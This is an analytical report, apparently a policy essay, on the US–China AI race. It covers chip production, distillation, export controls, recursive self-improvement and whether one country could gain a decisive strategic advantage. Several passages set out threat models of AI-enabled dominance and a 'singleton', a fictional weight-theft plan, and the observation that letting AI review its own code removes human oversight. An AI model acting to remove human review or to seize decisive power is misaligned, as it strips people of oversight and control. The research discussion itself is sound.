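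This helps explain why some estimates sound much more optimistic about Huawei. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculates in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of logic dies a year for Huawei's Ascend chips if they made nothing else. But each chip also needs memory. McGuire notes that SemiAnalysis itself expected Huawei to have as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because of a memory shortage. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 800,000 finished chips, so even recent production is very uncertain.

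Huawei also depends on foreign memory. In Epoch AI's middle estimate, about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produced in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

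By then, China should be making much more memory, and its chips' weaker performance will become the main problem. Export controls on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, prevent Chinese factories from making transistors as small as those in Nvidia's chips. Huawei plans to get around this by stacking layers of logic, but the first Ascend chip built that way is not due until 2030.

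These comparisons make China look weaker by leaving out other Chinese chipmakers, and make the United States look weaker by leaving out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. They also cover only one year's production. China's share of the world's existing compute is larger than its share of that production because it includes years of imports.

#### Can China train a frontier model on its own chips?

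Huawei makes only a small share of the world's AI chips, but on paper its 2026 output still equals about three data centres the size of Colossus in late 2025. If Beijing put a third of those chips in one place, it would have enough for a training run that would have been near the frontier a year earlier. It would have far too few to serve the world's customers as well.

Getting the chips to work together is harder. In August 2025, DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). A large training run can keep thousands of chips working in step for weeks, so a fault in one can delay the rest. Answering customers is easier to divide into separate jobs. Epoch AI expects half of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to be a version designed mainly for reading customers' prompts, which can be done with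 slower memory.

Chips that are unsuitable for training can still help China train models, because laboratories that use Huawei's chips to serve customers can keep their scarcer Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek and Z.ai have also been working with Huawei on systems that could both train models and serve customers. Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

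### How much of China's progress is copying?

The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese strategy has some independent support. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models were learning from the answers of ChatGPT and other American models, according to *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, an article on the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that laboratories distil to avoid investing in their own training data.

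That evidence shows distillation is common, but not how many months it saves. The agencies say it makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but their summary gives no figure. The former researcher's account suggests a laboratory could produce its own data if it had to, though this would cost more.

Some of the best evidence that Chinese laboratories do original work comes from advocates of tighter export controls. McGuire writes that China equals or surpasses the United States in research talent and algorithmic innovation. Anthropic accepts that Chinese laboratories are innovating, though not enough to overcome their shortage of compute. The only obvious reason either has to exaggerate Chinese research ability is that it makes chips look like the decisive American advantage.

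Moonshot says the gains in Kimi K3 came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. Outsiders can check only part of this claim, because a model's published weights show whether its architecture is new but not where its training data came from. Moonshot could be right about the architecture even if it also trained K3 on the outputs of American models. Reuters' source says only that the company has been distilling, not how much K3 gained from it.

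Chinese laboratories probably do much of their own work on architecture and efficiency and use distillation to save time and money in post-training. If so, stopping distillation would noticeably slow their progress, especially in coding, reasoning and work by AI agents, but would not end it.

### What strict controls would leave open

Even if Washington ended sales of advanced chips to China and stopped smuggling and large rentals, and every American laboratory blocked distillation, Chinese laboratories would still have published research, open-weight models, their own researchers, Huawei's chips and the American chips already in China. Theft of model weights would also remain a danger, since only good security at American laboratories can prevent it.

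The effect on compute would build gradually. If frontier training runs keep growing 4.2-fold a year, a fixed stock of chips that is enough for a frontier run today would provide about a quarter of the compute needed in a year and 6 per cent in two years. In the compute model, a follower whose supply stopped growing would fall almost seven months further behind every year.

Huawei would keep China's chip supply growing slowly. If Chinese training runs eventually had only 4 per cent as much compute as American ones, the lag would settle at about 15 months. At 1 per cent, it would be nearly 22 months. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months therefore looks achievable in principle, but only if China ran almost entirely on new domestic chips and did not pool them. The older American chips would also take time to become obsolete, which makes the upper end of that range hard to reach by 2028.

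Like Ding, Chan thinks switching to domestic hardware could make Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign restrictions, though he expects the gap with American models to widen first. He thinks the real test is how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform. If one came within a few months of the frontier, it would show that blocking American chips no longer makes catching up hard.

Comparing Chinese companies should help show which route matters most. Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other developers do. If those two fall behind in 2027 while DeepSeek keeps pace, rented compute probably mattered more. If all the companies the agencies named slow down together, particularly in reasoning and coding, distillation probably mattered more. If none of them slows down even though officials refuse most rental licences and American laboratories keep distillation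 blocked, Chinese progress depended less on either route than Washington believed.

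## Whether self-improving AI would make a lead permanent

The estimate that China would be 15 to 22 months behind if it relied on its own chips assumes that American research keeps its present pace. Recursive self-improvement could speed up that pace, because a laboratory whose AI does research would work faster as its AI improved. Some strategists conclude that a lead of a few months could then become permanent and let its holder dominate the world.

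*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". It claims that self-improvement would widen a small lead until nobody could close it, and that a country with such a lead could easily disarm its rivals. Either claim could be true without the other. A lead might last for decades without giving the United States any way to overcome China's nuclear weapons, or a six-month lead might be enough to disarm China if a powerful new weapon came early.

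### How the feedback loop works

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* why self-improving AI might not make a lead permanent. Ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances, so even as AI systems get better at research, they might only just keep up with the harder problems. Progress could slow even at a laboratory that had automated all its research.

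Cunningham and colleagues describe this balance with an elasticity, E, which measures how algorithmic efficiency affects the speed of further improvement. Efficiency doubles when a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train. E is the percentage change in how fast researchers improve efficiency when efficiency is 1 per cent higher and the numbers of people and chips stay the same.

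- If E is below 1, the growth rate of efficiency falls over time.
- If E is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant rate.
- If E is above 1, growth keeps speeding up without extra people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration".

Each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent if E is 1.2, and lowers it by about 13 per cent if E is 0.8.

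E is the sum of two effects. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds more algorithms. The strength of the second effect is the product of its two links, so it is weak if better algorithms hardly improve the AI or if better AI hardly helps with research.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses a simpler model in which the speed of improvement depends on "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving a system, and "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If the AI supplies more and more of the effort and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) objects that recalcitrance may also rise with intelligence. If optimization power and recalcitrance both rise in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows linearly, without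 exploding.

### What a speed-up would do to a seven-month lag

Suppose the American frontier rises by 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index and China is seven months behind, so the capability gap is about 9 points. Suppose self-improvement then quadruples the American pace to 60 points a year. These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast.

| Situation | Capability gap | Time China needs to match the newest American model |
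|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 9 points | 7 months |
| China still copies each advance after seven months | 35 points | 7 months |
| China keeps its old pace, one year after the speed-up | 54 points | 43 months |

If China keeps copying the United States at the same seven-month lag, the gap settles at 35 points, which is how much the United States gains in seven months at its new speed. If China instead keeps its old pace of 15 points a year, it starts 9 points behind and falls another 45 behind over the year. It then needs 43 months to reach the level the United States has already reached.

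Epoch AI's usual way of measuring the lag would miss most of this change. At the end of the year in the last row, the American frontier would have passed China's level only 11 months earlier. Officials would see the lag grow by four months, but China would be more than three and a half years from matching the newest American model.

China could keep the lag at seven months without copying anything. If its own AI began to speed up research on reaching the level at which American progress took off, China would accelerate seven months after the United States, and the gap would again settle at 35 points. China would stay at its old pace only if American laboratories protected their methods and something prevented China's own AI from speeding up its research. A shortage of chips might at least partly block that speedup, since automated researchers need compute both to operate and to run experiments.

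Even the 43-month lag is not permanent, because China would eventually catch up if American progress stopped after that year. The lead would be permanent only if the United States kept improving at least as fast as China indefinitely.

### How long each round takes

Ord (2026) says in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But he thinks the most extreme kind of intelligence explosion is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

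Those models treat improvement as continuous. In practice it comes in rounds, because an AI has to design a change, someone has to test it, and the next system may need months of training. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time" and shows why it matters with an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AIs working as researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They run on those computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years, by which time computing speed would in theory be infinite.

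Self-improving AI could improve without limit in a finite time only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every generation takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year. If each makes AI 20 per cent better, AI would be about nine times better after a year, which is extremely fast but still exponential growth.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. At first, AI would improve at the speed of human research. As AI took over the research, each round of improvement would get shorter, so the growth rate would climb. Once the rounds were as short as possible, growth would continue at a fast but constant rate until AI approached some ceiling.

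The first country to speed up would gain the most while its rounds of AI self-improvement were getting shorter and its rival's were not. Once both countries reached their top speed, the percentage gap between their capabilities might stop growing. If AI capability has a ceiling, the follower would catch up as the leader approached it. But if that ceiling is high, the leader might already be able to do anything it wanted by then.

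The two countries' AI systems might stop improving at different levels of capability. Ord notes that an intelligence explosion could stall early because of limitations in the AI that started it. A country that began with a worse design could get stuck at a lower level, or a latecomer with a better design could overtake the leader.

A lead could matter greatly even without an intelligence explosion. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research progress ten times as fast. If China got the same speed-up seven months after the United States, American AI would by then have made nearly six years of progress at the old pace.

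### Where research could get stuck

When AI speeds up one part of a job, the slower parts limit how fast the whole job can go. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude writes code so quickly that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic. If human review takes a fifth of a project's time and AI does everything else instantly, the project goes only five times as fast. Letting AI review its own code would remove that limit, but the project would lose the safeguard of human review.

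The need for compute to run experiments may be a harder limit to overcome. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research compute for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. Millions of automated researchers would soon have more ideas than they had compute to test. Choosing experiments better would help, but economists who tried to measure how well research labour can replace experimental compute got inconclusive results.

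A shortage of compute would slow an intelligence explosion but make the American lead more secure, because the United States has far more chips. If AI were clever enough to need few experiments, progress would be faster and China could join in more easily. Export controls would therefore protect a lead less well under the conditions that favour the most dramatic explosion.

A leaked idea might also help the follower less than it helps the leader. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that pretraining algorithms have improved efficiency by about 2.5 times a year at the scale of frontier models but only 1.5 times at small scale. Some discoveries help only in very large training runs, so a country with smaller data centres could know exactly how they work and still not get the full benefit.

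AI may also improve only some parts of its own development. If two necessary steps each take half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing, total efficiency only doubles, and progress then stalls until the other step improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts". A lead could widen suddenly during a spurt, then shrink as the follower made the same easy improvements.

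A shortage of good data could have a similar effect. AI can practise coding and mathematics on its own because a computer can check the answers, but it may improve more slowly at work where success is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration of this kind is more likely in the near term than a broad one. American AI might then be years ahead of Chinese AI at writing software but only months ahead at advising a general or running a factory.

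A company with better AI can sell more of it and use the revenue to buy more chips and data, which can ease some of these limits. Revenue takes longer to have an effect than a better algorithm does, and cheap Chinese copies would reduce the leader's revenue by taking its customers.

### The evidence from 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Anthropic now publishes an index of AI's role in its own research and development. In September 2026 the company reported no sustained doubling in the pace of that work. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up came the following month. The two findings are compatible, and both are well below the fourfold speed-up in the illustration.

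The companies also report signs of acceleration. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April, compared with 50 per cent for its models from 2025. AI is becoming more useful in research by both measures, but having AI do a larger share of the work does not translate directly into faster progress.

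Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities, and the result has to be greater than 1:

- The return to research. Algorithmic efficiency and the resources devoted to research have each roughly tripled every year, so they set this at 1.
- The rise in research productivity from each extra point on Epoch AI's index, which nobody has measured well.
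- The effect of algorithmic efficiency on the index, which they put at 6.5.

Each extra point would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. To see how close Anthropic was to that threshold, they used a survey in which its staff said Claude had made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that comes to about 9 per cent a point. This is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining, though the loop seems to be getting stronger.

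That conclusion could easily change. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting post-training and all other sources of improvement. If that is right and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point, and a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. But if Claude only doubled productivity, the gain was about 4 per cent a point, which is below both thresholds. The 9 per cent figure is an average since February 2025, and the most recent points probably added more.

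Ord argues that measurements over a short period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, because a feedback loop can strengthen for a while and then fade, or start weakly and strengthen later. He still counts an elasticity above 1 as evidence for an explosion. But the estimates are too rough to be much help when the true value is close to 1, and Cunningham and colleagues calculate a value near 1.

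Forecasters already took the possibility seriously before these results appeared. In August 2025, METR asked how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records.

### A small lead and a planned theft

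*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional story that shows how self-improvement might affect the rivalry. In it, an American company called OpenBrain trains its models to be especially good at AI research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026, and China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute.

With its model Agent-1, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. In mid-2026 Beijing starts to pool researchers and chips from China's laboratories in a group led by DeepCent. Chinese intelligence also plans to steal OpenBrain's model weights but may get only one chance, so China's leaders have to choose between stealing Agent-1 immediately and waiting for a better model, when OpenBrain's security might be too good. By January 2027 an improved Agent-1 can double the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic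 progress, and its successor, Agent-2, can triple it.

The better a stolen model is at research, the more it helps the thief make the next advance. Suppose DeepCent had enough compute to get the full benefit of any model it stole. With Agent-1, it would do 12 months' worth of algorithmic research in eight months. If it instead worked unaided for six months and then stole Agent-2, it would do the same amount of research in the same eight months, and from then on it would work twice as fast as it would with Agent-1. A thief can gain a lot by waiting for a better model, so a laboratory needs to improve its security before it has trained the model most worth stealing.

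The theft would sharply reduce the American lead. DeepCent would then have the same model as OpenBrain but less compute for running it and testing the ideas it produced, so the lead would start to grow again unless China's spies could repeat the theft.

AI progress in late 2026 was not obviously slower than in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms, so tripling the pace of algorithmic research would double the overall pace. METR's 1.9-fold speed-up is close to that. The comparison is loose because AI was already helping researchers at the start of METR's comparison year, and METR did not attribute the whole speed-up to AI.

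Kokotajlo and his co-authors say their forecast is much less certain after 2026, and that AI might improve up to about five times slower or faster than they describe. In November 2025 they added that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, but that they had always thought it more likely than not that AGI would arrive after 2027.

### Would the first country dominate?

Bostrom's argument that AI could give one project a decisive strategic advantage depends on how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. If this takes days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before its nearest rival begins, even if it is only a few months ahead. If it takes decades, rivals have time to copy, steal or buy what they need. If it takes months or years, rivals may or may not catch up in time.

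The leader would then have to turn its AI into power over others. Amadori and colleagues list the means that supporters of the dominance doctrine expect, including cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, vast swarms of drones, effective missile defences and automated factories that mass-produce these weapons. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility that superintelligence would produce a "wonder weapon" that could break through cyber defences and cut an enemy's leaders off from their forces. Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would be decisive even against a country with nuclear weapons, partly because robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

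Bostrom thinks a project with such an advantage might use it to create a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker that can stop anyone from challenging it. The lead would then be permanent for political reasons.

One problem with this argument is that an AI can design an interceptor in an afternoon, but building thousands of them takes much longer. *AI 2027* and the illustration above both concern progress in software. A 43-month lead would leave far more time for building weapons than a seven-month lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites sceptics who make a similar point about procurement and production, as well as analysts who think spies would make any advantage short-lived.

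### Fearon's nuclear objection

According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), the superpowers avoided total war during the Cold War because each expected that if it attacked, the other would destroy it in a second strike. To dominate China by force, the United States would have to prevent a Chinese second strike.

James Fearon doubts that self-improving AI could make a lead permanent. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution," a chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (RAND, 2025), he argues that nuclear powers would remain vulnerable to each other even after AGI, because even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect their missiles.

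To prevent nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to get almost everything right. Suppose a country has 600 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95 per cent of them, leaving 30. If missile defences stop 90 per cent of those, three still get through, and each could destroy much of a city. For a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 30, the defences would have to be about 99.65 per cent reliable against each warhead. Because the attacker could not rehearse the whole operation, it would have to trust its AI's prediction that everything would work.

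Supporters of the dominance doctrine can reply that superintelligence might avoid the problem by disabling the command system, so that nobody could give the order to launch. But China could prepare for that, for instance by authorizing submarine commanders to fire if they lost contact. That would make its deterrent harder to disable and an accidental war more likely.

The stronger reply is that the United States wouldn't need to conquer China to win. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* asks whether China would expect to be "near-totally disempowered", meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would stop being a great power. Nuclear weapons offer much less protection against those outcomes than against invasion. The Soviet Union had thousands of them when it collapsed in 1991. An American economy growing many times faster than China's could leave Beijing safe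 from invasion but with little influence.

Fearon's objection therefore counts against domination by force, but the trailing country could still suffer a large and lasting loss of influence. He also thinks AGI could spread weapons of mass destruction to many more people and weaken social cohesion, dangers that would remain even if one country were ahead.

Others doubt that even a huge advantage brings control. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to get the political results it wanted. He thinks that imposing American values on China without unacceptable moral harm would take an unprecedented advantage. These examples are fair warnings but not conclusive. Superintelligence might be able to run an occupation or persuade a population far better than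 American officials did, and a ruthless government might not care about the moral harm.

### The American atomic monopoly

The American monopoly on atomic bombs gave the United States unparalleled international influence, according to AI Frontiers. But the monopoly did not give it control, and in 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The United States and its allies supplied the city by air for almost a year until he lifted the blockade. The monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Spies inside the Manhattan Project had helped Soviet scientists copy the American design.

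The four-year US nuclear monopoly was thus not enough to dominate the Soviet Union, or at least the United States never used it that way. The country had few bombs in the early years and could not be sure they would stop the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe. American leaders also had political and moral reasons not to start another world war. The episode shows how one government behaved with a limited number of weapons, but a government with superintelligence might have more options.

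China is in a stronger position than the Soviet Union was during the American nuclear monopoly, because it already has nuclear weapons. But a superintelligence could help design a better successor, which a bomb could not. By 1949 the Soviet Union had matched the most important part of the American achievement, while a country that copied a four-year-old superintelligence might face a far more capable one. The analogy is more useful as a warning that technology leaks and monopolies are hard to exploit than as a guide to how long an AI lead would last.

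### What would settle the two disputes

Better data from the laboratories could show whether self-improvement is lengthening the lead. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how quickly the laboratories' algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide their research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ord suggests that governments consider requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and post-training. If generation times kept getting shorter and each point of capability brought a larger gain in research productivity than the last, the case for a lasting lead would be much stronger.

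If self-improvement makes leads grow, this should show up among the American companies before it shows up between the US and China. Amadori and colleagues quote an old Anthropic pitch to investors, which said that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still releasing flagship models within days of each other. If one company's lead over the other two starts to grow with every release, even though all three have similar chips and talent, self-improvement is a likely reason. If they stay close together, a small lead is not yet compounding much. But a company could hide its progress by keeping its best model for internal use.

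Nobody can test in advance whether being first would be decisive. It would help to know whether AI makes it possible to track submarines continuously, or whether missile defences can stop realistic attacks with decoys, but governments would keep most of those results secret. The time factories took to turn an AI's designs into working weapons would also matter, and outsiders could observe that more easily.

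Beijing may have to decide whether to race, or to sabotage American projects, before it knows the answers.

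## Whether China is racing to superintelligence

China's published plans, its companies' statements and Beijing's handling of chips suggest that the Chinese government is not yet trying to build superintelligence before the United States. Several Chinese companies want to build very advanced AI, but they have much less money and compute than their American rivals. Little is known about what the armed forces want.

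### What would count as racing

A country is racing to superintelligence if it prioritizes advancing frontier AI over using and spreading the AI that already exists. China could therefore want superintelligence, or compete with American companies for customers, without racing.

Much of what Beijing does would make sense whether or not it was racing to superintelligence. It would have reason to build its own chip industry anyway, because American export controls make the supply of foreign chips unreliable, and it needs data centres to run AI in factories and hospitals. The most revealing decisions are those that would speed up a race to superintelligence but slow the wider use of AI, or the reverse. For example, Beijing could take chips from companies that serve customers and give them all to one laboratory.

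### General AI in the Five-Year Plan

In March 2026, China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030. In Euclera's English translation, *15th Five Year Plan*, officials promise to encourage innovation in AI agents, robots and similar technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese sentence, which appears in the online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has no word for "actively". Its term for general AI can also mean "general-purpose" AI, which is useful for many tasks but need not match people at every one.

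Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the plan's mention of AGI the first explicit reference to it in a major national policy document. In the comments on the post, one reader objects that the phrase has been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. A reply says that a five-year plan carries more weight because officials' promotions usually depend on its priorities.

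Even so, the commitment is slight. Trivium China thinks the word "exploring" shows Beijing is not convinced that scaling up today's models is the only route to general AI. Johanna Costigan points out in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that the government's annual work report from the same month does not mention AGI, and concludes that officials see it as a longer-term goal.

Costigan also says that the phrase about pathways is the closest the plan comes to mentioning AGI, but in Euclera's translation, one of the plan's goals for brain science is to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". That goal is listed alongside new treatments for brain diseases, so it looks more like a research project than a national drive to overtake the United States.

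The chapter on computing power and algorithms in China's five-year plan sets no target for training compute and no date for general AI, though other parts of the plan have firm numbers, such as about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power and 500,000 new base stations for advanced 5G. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports that the government does have a target for adoption, which is to integrate AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030 through its AI+ Initiative.

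The plan's AI+ section covers science, industry, consumer products, public services, government and international cooperation. Its examples include forecasting renewable energy output and helping local clinics diagnose patients. Transformer notes that the initiative's text never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that China's top economic planning body has compared AI with the steam engine and electricity. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) emphasizes that officials want AI adopted throughout the economy in a form they can monitor and steer.

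### What Beijing does with money and chips

State support for chips is the best material evidence of a race. Under the plan, the government will take "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies. Trivium China found a hint of what that means in an article in the Central Party School's journal, which gave legislation, massive subsidies and rules favouring local production as examples of unconventional methods used abroad.

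Some support is already in place or has been proposed. Charles Sun writes in the DigiChina forum that the finance ministry has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. But Trivium China found no explicit announcement of a massive new subsidy programme in the March documents.

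The way Beijing supports its chipmakers also slows its AI laboratories. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) describes pressure from Chinese leaders to use domestic hardware, even though DeepSeek had to delay a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips. Beijing has also made companies ask for approval before they buy Nvidia's H200s. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would probably want its laboratories to have the best chips available, whoever made them. Accepting slower progress now for independence later makes more sense if Beijing expects the contest to last a decade or more. Officials may also worry about the security of American chips, but this policy is still the strongest evidence that they are not racing to superintelligence.

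The plan also includes a national network for pooling computing power. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that the network is meant to send work to data centres with spare capacity. Sharing out small jobs in this way would do little for frontier training, although pooling computing power sounds like preparation for a huge training run.

The promise to study the feasibility of "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters" is more significant. Such a cluster could train a frontier model or serve millions of customers, so building one would not prove that China is racing to superintelligence, but reserving it for one laboratory would come close to proving it. Transformer reported in 2026 that the Chinese government had made no concerted move to centralise compute.

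### What officials fear

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published a warning about AI in September 2026. According to an Associated Press report in Sowetan, he feared that "hostile forces" would use AI to threaten the country's political system and spread rumours with deepfakes. He also named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that makes it easier to turn software flaws into weapons. These fears are mostly about what China's enemies could do with AI, and they give Beijing a reason to control AI at home but also to want models as powerful as the American ones.

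An article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further in November. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes its warning that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. However, some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view, and the article does not call for slowing down.

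Warnings like this are not clear evidence against a race. An official who believes in an intelligence explosion has reason to fear both losing control of AI and the United States reaching superintelligence first. If Beijing has held back mainly because it doubted that superintelligence was possible, the *Qiushi* article could be an early sign that those doubts are fading.

Xi Jinping's public position is more conventional. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A country that is behind has good reason to say this whether or not it is trying to catch up.

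### What the companies want

Alibaba has the most explicit ambition, since its chief executive has announced a plan to develop superintelligence. But not all of its planned $53 billion investment is a bet on superintelligence, because some of it will pay for data centres that serve its cloud customers.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI. According to jacquesthibs, Z.ai hopes to make the successor to its current model "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has described recursive self-improvement as "a very plain idea". Still, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI, but not superintelligence, seriously. They may see self-improving AI as a cheaper way to do research rather than a way to dominate anyone.

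Their budgets are modest. Transformer notes that Z.ai had raised about $2 billion from investors and its share sale, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Qian thinks that American fears about China often come from mistaking ambitions for achievements, and these announcements are easy to misread in that way.

Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao think AGI will need a body so that it can interact with the physical world. If they are right, putting AI into robots and factories is a step towards AGI as well as a way to spread existing technology. That makes Beijing's enthusiasm for robots weaker evidence against a race than it first appears.

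Chinese companies release models quickly. DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, and in July Moonshot released Kimi K3 while Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max. But they are also competing with each other. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies that make competitive models, including a food-delivery business, while the American frontier is largely a contest between three companies.

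Competition among Chinese AI laboratories would lead to frequent model releases even if the government had no interest in superintelligence. It also spreads China's scarce chips among many laboratories. If the government were in a hurry to overtake the United States, it would probably merge some of the laboratories or make them share chips.

### What the armed forces want

Janes reports that the Five-Year Plan prioritises the People's Liberation Army's move towards "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI, autonomous systems and networked information. An army can use AI to pilot drones or choose targets without having superintelligence, so this looks more like military adoption of AI than a race to the frontier.

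This evidence is weak because armies do not publish their most sensitive research. Chinese officers could also come to want superintelligence for defense. If they believed American AI might one day find China's submarines or block its missiles, they would have a strong argument for building an equally capable system.

### Two readings of the evidence

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race, and they do not think China is talking or acting as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They limit this judgment to China's public behavior.

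Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reach a similar view in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China. They report that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think today's methods are probably not enough to reach it. They found no sign of major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project. But their article appears to date from 2025, and the acceleration of American AI since then could have changed some advisers' minds.

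Others think the race has already begun. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) treats competition for AI dominance as unavoidable and cooperation as unlikely, so it recommends that the United States seek "decisive technical superiority". *AI and Global Security* (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers.

The Five-Year Plan gives this reading some support. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the 2021 plan. He also points to its military metaphors, such as storming "heavily fortified positions", and to its talk of winning the "strategic initiative" in fierce international competition. He thinks Chinese and American strategy are more alike than they seem, since both governments want to develop AI faster and spread it more widely.

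This shows that Beijing wants to win a broad technological contest, but not that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. The evidence better fits Kyle Chan's account in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, which says Chinese developers are racing "along other axes", including efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical machines. In Sullivan and Feldman's scheme, even a country that competes hard in these areas does not count as racing.

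### Why following may be the better choice

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that Beijing's strategy is to catch up in chips, which may take ten years. In this account, China accepts models that are a year or two behind until then, uses smuggled chips and American discoveries to keep the lag from growing, and puts its models to work in robots, drones and factories faster than the United States does. The account rests mostly on personal conversations, but it matches China's official emphasis on adoption and domestic chips.

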